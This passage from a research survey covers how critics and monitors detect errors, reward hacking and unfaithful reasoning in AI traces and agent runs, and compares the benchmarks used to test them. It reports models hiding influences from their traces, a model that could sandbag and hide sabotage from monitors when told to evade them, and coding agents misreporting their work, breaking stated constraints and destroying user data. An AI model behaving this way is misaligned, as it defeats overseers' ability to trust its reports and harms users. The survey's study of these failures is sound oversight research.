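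| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Truncated-reasoning test | Reading the trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Programming | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The logic scores are weaker evidence about hidden causes. For the logic tasks, GPT-5 labelled a response a hack if the answer was correct but the reasoning contained a material error. A capable critic could in principle find such errors by reading the trace, as with other mistakes in long traces.

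The method also fails when hacking becomes too common. In mathematics, the score fell to 16% once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering program tends to form groups of similar size. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters more early on, when developers can still intervene.

In one such intervention, they stopped training on the hinted mathematics problems early, sampled new responses, discarded those that looked like hacks, and trained the model further on the rest. Accuracy that did not depend on the hint rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when they used the truncated-reasoning test to choose the responses and 32.0% when they chose at random. Training without any loophole gave 48.4%, so filtering recovered only part of the accuracy lost to hacking.

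A critic cannot apply either method just by reading, because the truncated-reasoning test requires running the generator from partial traces and checking its answers, and gradient fingerprints require access to the generator's parameters. A developer could run either method and add the score to the critic's input, but an outside reviewer of a commercial model usually could not.

### Whether an omission is an error

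If the answer is right and the working is sound, it is debatable whether leaving out a cause of the answer counts as an error. One argument that it does is that some people read traces to learn how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 also treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38%. A doctor who reads a trace to learn why a model suggested a diagnosis will be misled if the trace omits a deciding factor, even if the diagnosis is correct.

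METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a trace can be incomplete as an explanation and still give a monitor enough information to detect dangerous plans. It compares the trace to a scratchpad, which a model uses when it cannot do all the work internally. On this view, a model may well leave out a simple hint, but it has to write something down when a task requires several steps, and dangerous plans are likely to be complex.

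To test this, METR wrote mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, and others required work, such as counting the letters in a phrase and adding 4,002. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

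The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. The strict definition required the trace to mention the clue, and the models' traces often did not, even with complex clues. METR's relaxed definition only required the trace to show every major step of working out the answer from the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace misstates where the numbers came from, but a reader can follow how they led to the answer. With clues that the models could not use without a trace, METR found only three plausible failures to meet the relaxed definition in 21,272 trajectories.

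METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Detection was almost as good for simple clues, whose use the traces often left out. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If one run in 100 relied on a clue, only about a fifth of the runs that o3 flagged would have used one.

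METR needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. METR reports that its results held up when it made modest attempts to get the models to obscure their reasoning.

Other evidence supports the idea that models use their traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions whose answers contained a particular element more than 99% of the time. Inserting text against that element into the trace made the element appear 73 to 92 percentage points less often. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also found that their trace reader did better when the hint required a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because the model then had to write out some of the work.

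However, needing a trace to reach the answer is not the same as needing it to process every influence on the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, demonstrate this with difficult classification tasks. In one, a model reads a patient's record and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one attribute at a time from the record and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. If it is correct with probability *p*₁ when the attribute is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, the attribute influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

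*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 40% when the patient's sex is removed, *R* is 20%. If sex appears as a reason for the diagnosis in only 1% of the correct traces, the traces omit most of its influence.

The researchers limited this analysis to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the trace could not be justifying an answer the model already had. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as a reason.

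They also checked whether the model took these attributes into account only at the end. They let it reason without an attribute, then added the attribute once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, although the model almost never acknowledged it there.

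These findings are compatible with METR's. METR's harder clues took several steps to decode, and those steps appeared in the trace, whereas a patient's sex needs no decoding and can slightly change how the model weighs other evidence at many points. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become informative about an influence once the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. Their experiments covered harmless influences in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often larger models leave harmful ones out of their traces.

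For a critic, an omission is worth reporting if the missing cause would change how much the user should trust the answer. A model that relied on a leaked answer may fail on the next problem without one. A user who doesn't know that their own remark influenced the answer might take it as independent confirmation.

Even the more optimistic view assumes that models do not learn to omit revealing information from their traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 3, 2026) reports that the model's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When evaluators told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

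OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it asked Astra to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and its other tests suggest Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on traces. METR's 2025 detection rates come from much older models and may not apply to Astra.

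### What a label requires

To label a trace as unfaithful, an annotator needs the results of repeated runs with and without the suspected cause, and even those may not show whether an individual trace is unfaithful.

Suppose a model answers B in 70 of 100 runs when the user suggests B, and in 30 of 100 runs without the suggestion. By the formula above, the suggestion influenced at least 40 of the 70 B answers (57%). If none of the 70 traces mentions the suggestion, at least 40 are unfaithful, but the runs do not show which ones. An annotator who labelled all 70 as unfaithful could be wrong about 30. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about sets of traces.

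Researchers can label individual traces if the model almost never succeeds without the suspected cause. METR came close to this by choosing problems that the model had failed ten times and whose answers are hard to guess. If the model solves one of these problems after seeing a clue, the clue very probably explains its success. The wrong-hint test used for the two detection methods also labels individual responses, but a single rerun can mislead when the model's answers vary by chance.

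Reading the traces more carefully does not replace these runs. In the programming experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.3 read responses from the cleaner group and judged 94–100% of them honest. By the wrong-hint test, only 55–59% of that group were honest. The figures are not directly comparable because GPT-5.3 read only 16 typical responses, but the researchers also concluded that it overestimated honesty.

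## Errors spread over many steps

A long agent run usually contains several clear mistakes, unlike an unfaithful trace, which may contain no false lines. The critic has to work out which of these mistakes, if any, caused the run to fail.

### Repaired, delayed and accumulated mistakes

A reasoning model can make a mistake and then correct it. For example, it might write that 7 × 8 is 54, doubt this and change it to 56. A critic that reports the 54 has correctly found an error in that line, but its report doesn't show whether the answer is wrong.

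A mistake can also cause damage much later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in which a web agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then made recovery attempts that also went wrong. The click looked ordinary, but failed recovery attempts often produce error messages and repetition, so a critic that looks for the worst-looking step will tend to choose one that is too late. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands its instructions in the first step but shows no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in an infinite loop.

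Finally, a run can fail even when each step is acceptable on its own. Suppose a user wants a 100-page manual shortened to no fewer than 70 pages, and the agent passes it to five helpers in turn, telling each to trim it lightly. Each helper cuts the least useful tenth of what it receives, and 59 pages remain. Undoing any one cut would leave only 66 pages, so correcting a single step would not fix the result.

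### Defining the decisive error

The usual definition of the decisive error comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published a benchmark called Who&When in 2025. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, restate it as a thought experiment about correcting one step. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ achieves its goal and 0 if it fails. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would follow if someone corrected step *t*, left all earlier steps alone, and the rest then went correctly. In a failed run, the decisive error is at step

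*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 0 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

The date-repairing agent's decisive error is its search, which missed a second file. With a better search, it would have edited both files and succeeded.

The condition that the rest goes correctly can lead to a harmless mistake being selected. Suppose the same agent had mistyped a file name at step 5 and fixed it at step 6, before the bad search at step 20. If someone corrects step 5 and everything afterwards goes correctly, the run succeeds, so a literal reading of the formula selects the typo. Annotators therefore have to use judgement, and Qi and colleagues' annotators separated repaired mistakes from those responsible for the failure.

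*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining the critical failure as the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. This definition can change which step is labeled. In one Who&When run, the dataset's label marks a failure that the agent overcame by switching from its web-browsing helper to its file-reading helper. *AGENTRX* places the critical failure later, where the agent invented a file path.

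### How errors and false alarms add up

If each step independently has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, a run of 100 steps is free of mistakes with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the agent repairs four mistakes in five, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and about 82% of 100-step runs finish with no unrepaired mistakes (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Repairing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that repaired nothing would have to make only one mistake in 500 steps to do as well.

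Real repair rates may be lower. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs from two benchmarks. They found 381 mistakes in 1,373 steps, or 7.6 per run. Excluding the one decisive mistake in each run, 61.9% of the mistakes were repaired by the agents. Another 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two but nothing later depended on the count. The remaining 31.4% persisted to the end.

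If agents repaired 62% of their mistakes, 68% of 100-step runs would finish with no unrepaired mistakes, instead of 82%. However, the annotators looked only at failed runs, and agents probably repair a larger share of mistakes in successful runs. Mistakes also aren't independent, since one often leads to another.

The same kind of sum applies to a critic that checks every step. If it raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of sound steps, and catches the one decisive error in a run of *n* steps with probability *r*, then over many runs the share of its flags that are right is about

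*r* / (*r* + *f*(*n* − 1))

With a false-alarm rate of *f* = 2% per step and *n* = 100 steps, the critic raises about two false alarms per run. Even if it always catches the decisive error, only about a third of its flags are right. If it catches half of the decisive errors, a fifth of its flags are right. A critic that catches every decisive error would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step for 90% of its flags to be right.

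Judging individual steps accurately isn't enough either. If a critic had flagged all 381 mistakes in the annotated runs and nothing else, only 50 of its flags (13%) would have pointed to a decisive error.

### Mistakes inside reasoning traces

Researchers have tested error detection on step-by-step reasoning with both critics and step-scoring models. A step-scoring model, usually called a process reward model, gives each step a score instead of writing a critique. The main test sets differ in where their errors came from:

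| Dataset | Cases | Source of the errors | What the labels mark | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRMBench | 6,216 | Mostly planted by GPT-4o in correct solutions | Each wrong step | 13.4 steps |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | Natural errors by various models | The earliest wrong step | 7.1 steps |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 | Natural errors by early reasoning models | Each wrong section | 16 sections |

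To build *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a redundant step. Another 165 cases contain no errors and test whether a model accepts different correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

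People scored 83.8 out of 100. The best of 25 models, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, and the best open step-scoring model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. The Qwen model scored 78.6 on confident false statements but only 50.4 on redundant steps, where people scored 80.2.

PRMBench plants errors in clean solutions, so it doesn't test whether a critic can distinguish an abandoned mistake from one that affects the answer. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that also uses planted errors, covers part of this gap. The 20 error types in its 2,995 solutions include two kinds of failed self-check. In one, the check accepts a wrong conclusion. In the other, it finds the mistake, but the correction introduces a new one. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored about 78 on both types. The benchmark also showed that step-scoring models tend to detect errors late.

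ProcessBench asks for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that the solution has none. Labels that stop at the first error avoid an awkward question: if step 3 is wrong and step 4 follows from it correctly, is step 4 right? The score combines the accuracy *a* on flawed solutions with the accuracy *b* on sound ones:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A critic that finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 72%. A critic that accepts every solution scores zero because it finds no errors.

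Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, improved results on ProcessBench without human labels. Their method starts with a language model's estimate of the probability that each step is correct, assuming the earlier steps are. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 for a three-step solution, the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error, so the prediction is step 2.

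The researchers then had the model score several solutions together, which let it compare them, and trained a step-scoring model to choose the positions that scored best. The result was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution separately.

DeltaBench comes closest to the traces that reasoning models now write. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset, which contains traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens, and the longest had 13,246. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked whether each section contained an error, whether it helped to reach the answer, and whether it included a reflection, where the model reconsiders its work.

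The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of only 40.8%. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than the small chat model GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces, which is a reason not to use one model as both generator and critic. These models are old by current standards, so the 40.8% is weak evidence of what a critic could do today.

In DeltaBench's annotations, about 68% of the reflections were useless, and 27% of the sections were redundant. A model that writes "wait" and goes back over its work has therefore not necessarily fixed its mistake. DeltaBench counts a section with a mistake as wrong even if a later section repairs it, so a critic that reports only unrepaired mistakes would score lower. That critic might still be more useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

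### Locating the error in a failed agent run

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that answer questions using the web and files. People built the teams by hand for 58 of the runs, and an algorithm assembled them for the other 126. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark, even the best reasoning models found the decisive step in fewer than 15% of runs.

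Newer models do better, but they are less accurate on benchmarks with longer runs. Qi and colleagues gave seven models a failed run, told them it had failed, and asked for the decisive step. They also tested their own method, TrajDebug, which runs on one of the seven, Qwen3-235B. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the annotated step exactly.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Qwen3-235B asked directly | Best model asked directly | TrajDebug |
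| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, algorithm-assembled teams | 8.7 | 42.1% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 29.3 | 42.8% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 51.6 | 17.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | 119.7 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 24.4% |

These rates are well above chance, since a random guess in a run of 120 steps is right less than 1% of the time. But TrajDebug's advantage on software projects is 21 correct runs out of 86 instead of 15, which is too few to say precisely how much it helps.

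The customer-service and software runs come from TrajErrBench, a set of 486 annotated failures that Qi and colleagues built. Three annotators labelled each run, and a label counted if at least two agreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In 8% of the software runs, no two annotators chose the same step. Some of a critic's apparent mistakes on long coding runs may therefore be cases where people would also disagree.

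The decisive errors in TrajErrBench often came in the middle or later part of a run, because the agents gathered information before making the important decisions. In the software runs, 73.4% of the decisive errors conflicted with the task instructions and 24.1% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output. A critic that reads only the last part of a long run may not see the instruction or output that an error conflicts with.

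In all these tests, the critic is told that the run failed. In ordinary use, it must first determine whether the run failed, and if it also checks successful runs, any decisive error it flags in them is a false alarm.

### Checking constraints one step at a time

Barke and colleagues built a second benchmark, AgentRx, with 170 failed runs. It includes customer-service tasks, cloud-service incidents, and web and file tasks from Who&When. Some runs come from MAST, an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues that sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. Annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours in all. Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs and agreed with a mean kappa of 0.89.

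Each critical failure belongs to one of nine categories:

- failing to follow instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- making an invalid tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding what the user wants
- lacking information that the user did not give
- being asked for something that no tool can do
- being blocked by a safety rule or access restriction
- a system failure

Misread tool output was among the most common, at 20.5% to 34.1% of failures depending on the source of the runs.

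The method, also called AgentRx, produces evidence for a model judge before the judge chooses a step:

1. A program converts the run into a standard format.
2. A language model writes general constraints from the descriptions of the tools and, if there is one, the policy the agent must follow. A shop's policy might require the customer's confirmation before a refund.
3. At each step, the model adds constraints that follow from the request and from what has happened so far.
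4. Each constraint has a condition that determines whether it applies to the step. If it does, a program checks it, or a language model does if the constraint requires interpretation.
5. Every violation goes into a log, with its step number and the evidence.
6. The judge reads the run and the log, often with a checklist of questions about the nine categories. It chooses the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, but can overrule the log.

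In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that the reported number must match the tool's response, recounted the options, and found a different number. The judge then received the agent's claim together with the contradictory data, so it didn't have to find the wrong number in a long conversation.

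With GPT-5 as the judge, the log of violations raised accuracy on customer-service runs from 29.9% to 42.7%. On the mixed set from MAST and Who&When, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 61.5%. On web and file tasks, the best setting reached only 36.4%, compared with 32.6% for the judge alone. Combining the log with the checklist on those tasks did reduce the average distance between the chosen step and the labelled one from 22.5 steps to 12.4, which leaves a developer who starts at the wrong step with less to read.

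Writing constraints step by step generally worked better than writing them all at once from the whole run, especially on longer runs, but it cost more. Even writing them all at once cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

A consequence of an error can violate a constraint when the error itself does not. In one run, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps on that basis. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety block at step 51, long after the false assumption. AgentRx also never correctly categorized failures caused by missing information from the user, although these made up a third of the customer-service failures. An agent that fails to ask for information violates a constraint only if someone has written one that requires it to ask.

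Trajectory datasets also become outdated as agents improve. The customer-service runs in AgentRx came from GPT-4o, which failed 39 of 115 retail tasks (34%). In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a newer model, GLM-5.1, failed 16% of the retail tasks in the successor benchmark. The two versions of the benchmark differ, but a stronger agent probably avoids some of GPT-4o's mistakes, so a critic that performs well on the older runs may be less accurate on the newer agent's failures.

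### Following a mistake to the end of the run

TrajDebug also collects evidence of individual mistakes, but it then traces what became of each one. It records a mistake only if it can quote both the wrong statement or action and what that contradicts, such as an instruction. It groups repeated signs of the same mistake, so planning, carrying out and confirming a wrong order counts as one mistake.

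For each mistake, TrajDebug then determines whether the agent later corrected it and whether it left a lasting effect. A wrong order that the agent cannot withdraw has a lasting effect. So does a mistake that the agent corrected only after using more than half of the run, because the agent may have had too little time left to finish. TrajDebug drops mistakes with no lasting effect, and a language model chooses the decisive error from the rest.

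Qi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Average accuracy on TrajErrBench fell from 38.6% to 31.3% without the check on what became of each mistake, and to 33.6% without the requirement for quoted evidence. It fell furthest, to 17.6%, when they cut the run short instead of giving the model summaries of distant steps. The same model scored 30.1% with none of the method's parts, so an elaborate procedure can do more harm than good if it loses the relevant text.

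GLM-5.1 retried the tasks it had failed, with TrajDebug's feedback on its errors added to its instructions. Its average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%, compared with 87.3% when the feedback came from a model that was simply asked to find the error. Some of the gain may have come just from having a second attempt, because the comparison did not include a retry without feedback.

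TrajDebug's advantage was clearer when the agent received advice from past failures and worked on different tasks. TrajDebug's feedback raised success by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while the simpler feedback lowered it on airline tasks and made no difference on software tasks.

### Methods that need no step labels

Because annotation takes so long, several groups have tried to locate errors without labelled steps. Yeh and colleagues train a small network, using only successful runs, to predict how a language model's internal representation of the run changes from one step to the next. In a failed run, each step's score is the squared distance between the actual representation and the predicted one, and the steps with the highest scores are the suspected errors.

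Yeh and colleagues trained a network on only 100 successful runs. They report better F1 scores than methods that prompt large models, at 200 to 5,000 times the speed. But the network may flag unusual steps that are correct and miss common mistakes that look ordinary. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who had developed a competing method, the network's top choice was the decisive step in 16.7% of Who&When runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 10.1% of runs by hand-built teams.

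Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without knowing which steps were wrong. It gives each step a basic score *S* for how unusual its internal representation is, and then adds evidence from later steps:

new score = *S* + γ × *B*

where *B* is an average of the later steps' scores. A later step counts for more if the language model pays more attention to the earlier step when processing it. The weight γ is between 0 and 1.

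For example, a wrong click might score 3 and a later failed search 4, so the search initially looks worse. If the search depends on the click, nothing depends on the search, and γ is 0.8, the click's score rises to 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 and the search's score stays at 4. The method thus uses obvious failures late in a run as evidence about their less obvious source.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 34.5% of runs by hand-built teams. The second figure is imprecise because it represents about 10 of 29 test runs. The researchers used labelled runs to choose settings such as γ, so the method still relies on some labels.

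Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with the version before it. If an action has probability π after training and π₀ before, its score is proportional to

log(π / π₀)

An action that training made less likely gets a negative score. Oh and colleagues report that, on Who&When, this score locates errors almost as accurately as a method trained specifically for that task. Computing it requires the model from both before and after training, and companies rarely publish both versions of their commercial systems.

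These scores don't explain what is wrong with a step, so they don't replace a critic, but they could help a critic choose where to look first in a run that is too long to read closely. Labels from planted errors are another substitute for annotation, but a method that finds planted errors well may not find natural ones as well. In *RecordRoute* (2026), by Duan, Li and colleagues, a locator found 90.9% of planted errors and 27.1% of natural ones, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

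### When no single step is to blame

All of this assumes that a failed run has a decisive step. Yeh and colleagues object that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. They also point out that annotators can't perform the definition's thought experiment, because they have no perfect replacement for the faulty step and can't regenerate the rest of the run.

When a run contains two independent mistakes, whether it has a decisive error depends on what is assumed to happen after one of them is corrected. Suppose the agent repairing dates misses the second file and also, in an unrelated edit, breaks the program's output. If only one mistake is corrected and the rest of the run stays as it was, the job still fails, so neither mistake is decisive. The definition instead assumes that the rest goes correctly, which makes the earlier mistake decisive simply because it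 came first.

The high agreement among annotators is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because annotators who must name one step can agree on the first serious mistake even if a later one would have caused the failure anyway. Agreement was high for customer service (a kappa of 0.91), where runs often fail because of one identifiable action, such as placing a wrong order. The lower agreement on software runs suggests that a single label suits long coding tasks less well.

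Yeh and colleagues instead label a set of steps. A step belongs to the set if it was wrong given what the agent knew, the agent never corrected it, and it contributed to the failure. Both mistakes in the date example qualify. AgentProcessBench labels every step, with 8,509 step labels for 1,000 runs (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026, *AgentAtlas*). This avoids having to choose one step to blame, but a developer can't tell from step labels alone which mistake to fix first.

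A critic that writes in ordinary language can also name both mistakes instead of choosing one step, and explain that fixing only one would not be enough. A benchmark that accepts only an exact match with one step would give the critic no credit for the second mistake, and might mark its whole answer wrong.

Marking a set of wrong steps would still miss the failure in the shortened manual, because each helper's cut was reasonable. The benchmarks described here have labels that mark wrong steps, so they do not measure how common such failures are. A useful critique of the manual would point out that 59 pages remain when the user wanted 70, and that nobody kept track of the total.

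## How the mix of errors has changed in real use

The available evidence suggests that agents write ordinary bugs less often than before, but that these bugs are still common and occur alongside the newer errors. Developers should therefore probably keep planted bugs in critic training data rather than concentrate only on the newer errors.

### What developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 public software projects. Of these, 12,231 took place in code editors, with assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 8,343 at the command line, mostly with Claude Code. Some come from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues used to study work reports. The rest come from developers who used a tool called SpecStory to publish their chat histories.

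Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. They used GPT-5.4 to extract 29,896 candidate episodes from the sessions, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model kept the 16,118 candidates it judged the quotations to support. Two experts examined 200 of these and accepted 93%. On 30 sessions, annotators gave the extraction an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.

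GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into seven categories. An episode can belong to more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Category | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
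| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project or problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Faulty implementation is the category closest to the bugs in older critic datasets. In one episode, a developer asked for more tests of a function that normalises years, and the agent wrote one that expected 1961 where the function correctly returned 1936.

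Inaccurate self-reporting resembles overclaiming but also includes claims of success that the agent's own trajectory may not contradict. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

The largest category, broken constraints, is neither an ordinary bug nor one of the four newer kinds of error. Some cases were minor, such as an agent asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. In a more serious case, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data, and its next changes would have deleted the user accounts again. A critic that reads one question and one answer can notice a broken constraint if the question states the constraint, but in a long session the developer may have stated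 it many messages earlier.

### Editor assistants and command-line agents

The table seems to show that command-line agents write better code and lie about it more. But the percentages are shares of the episodes in each setting, and editor sessions had many more episodes for their length. Tang and colleagues counted 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 at the command line. Multiplying these figures by the shares gives a rough number of episodes per 1,000 user messages:

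| Category | Editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty implementation | 30 | 4 |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 27 | 14 |

Developers complained about misreporting roughly half as often per message at the command line, although it made up a larger share of their complaints there.

This doesn't establish that command-line agents are more honest. Developers tend to give them larger jobs, so one message can start much more work, and a developer who watches less of that work may notice fewer faults. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks. The figures also depend on which data are included. Faulty implementation accounted for 11.65% of command-line episodes in the SpecStory sessions alone, but 8.49% when SWE-chat is included.

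### A growing share of a shrinking total

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about 8 per 1,000 user messages each month, according to the fitted trend. Faulty implementation, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work each became a smaller share of the episodes, while broken constraints and misreporting each became a larger share.

A larger share can still mean fewer errors. Imagine that developers object to 100 errors in 1,000 messages, and that 20 of these are misreports. Later, they object to only 50 errors in 1,000 messages, and 25% of these are misreports. The share has risen from 20% to 25%, but the number of misreports has fallen from 20 to 12.5, a drop of 37.5%. In general,

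new rate / old rate = (new total / old total) × (new share / old share)

which here is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. With the total cut in half, misreports would have to reach 40% of all errors just to stay as frequent as before. Tang and colleagues report the trend in each category's share but not in its rate, so their results do not tell us whether misreporting has become more or less frequent per message.

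Even the growing share of misreporting may have little to do with changes in how agents behave. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up more of the episodes, became more common over the period. If the shares stayed fixed at 20.36% in editors and 26.66% at the command line, while command-line sessions went from 10% to 60% of all episodes, the overall share would rise from 21.0% to 24.1%.

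The share of misread intentions fell significantly overall but rose slightly, though not significantly, in both settings. The overall trend in these data can therefore differ from the trend within each setting. For misreporting, the direction of change is the same in both settings, and splitting the data makes a real trend harder to detect, so misreporting may still have risen modestly within each.

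The share of broken constraints rose significantly both in editors and at the command line, so the move to the command line cannot fully explain the rise. The share of faulty implementation fell significantly in editors and fell at the command line too, but not significantly. The move to the command line could also account for some of the drop in total episodes, because command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message and Tang and colleagues report the drop only for all sessions combined.

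### Errors that developers did not notice

The dataset includes an error only if a developer noticed it and objected in the chat. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it, so ordinary bugs are probably undercounted. The undercount may also have changed over time. If developers read less of the code as they delegated more, they would complain about fewer bugs even if the agents' code had not improved.

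Special-casing is even harder to find this way. A developer has no reason to object to code that passes the known tests until somebody runs it on another input, which may happen weeks after the session ends. If the developer does object during the session, the complaint will probably be classed as faulty implementation, because none of the seven categories is specific to special-casing.

There is no category for unfaithful traces either, and a developer could hardly detect one by reading it. We therefore can't judge how common these two errors are from the few complaints about them, if there are any.

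Misreporting also goes unnoticed. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of work reports instead of waiting for complaints, and found unfaithful claims in more than a third of them. Tang and colleagues' second pass probably removed some real cases as well, because it rejected roughly 4,900 candidates in which an agent was accused of not doing something it may have done outside the recorded chat. The rule was sensible because many of the chat histories omit tool calls, but the missing trajectories limit what even a careful reader can establish about misreporting.

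### Older and newer models on the same tasks

The sessions can't show how errors differ between generations of models. SpecStory does not record which model an assistant used, and Claude models wrote almost 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated. Developers also give newer models harder work. Experiments that give several models the same tasks avoid these problems but lack the variety of real use.

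The most informative study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR took 95 software repair tasks that five models had attempted and asked the projects' maintainers to review the changes that passed the automated tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, passed the tests on 30 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, passed them on 63.

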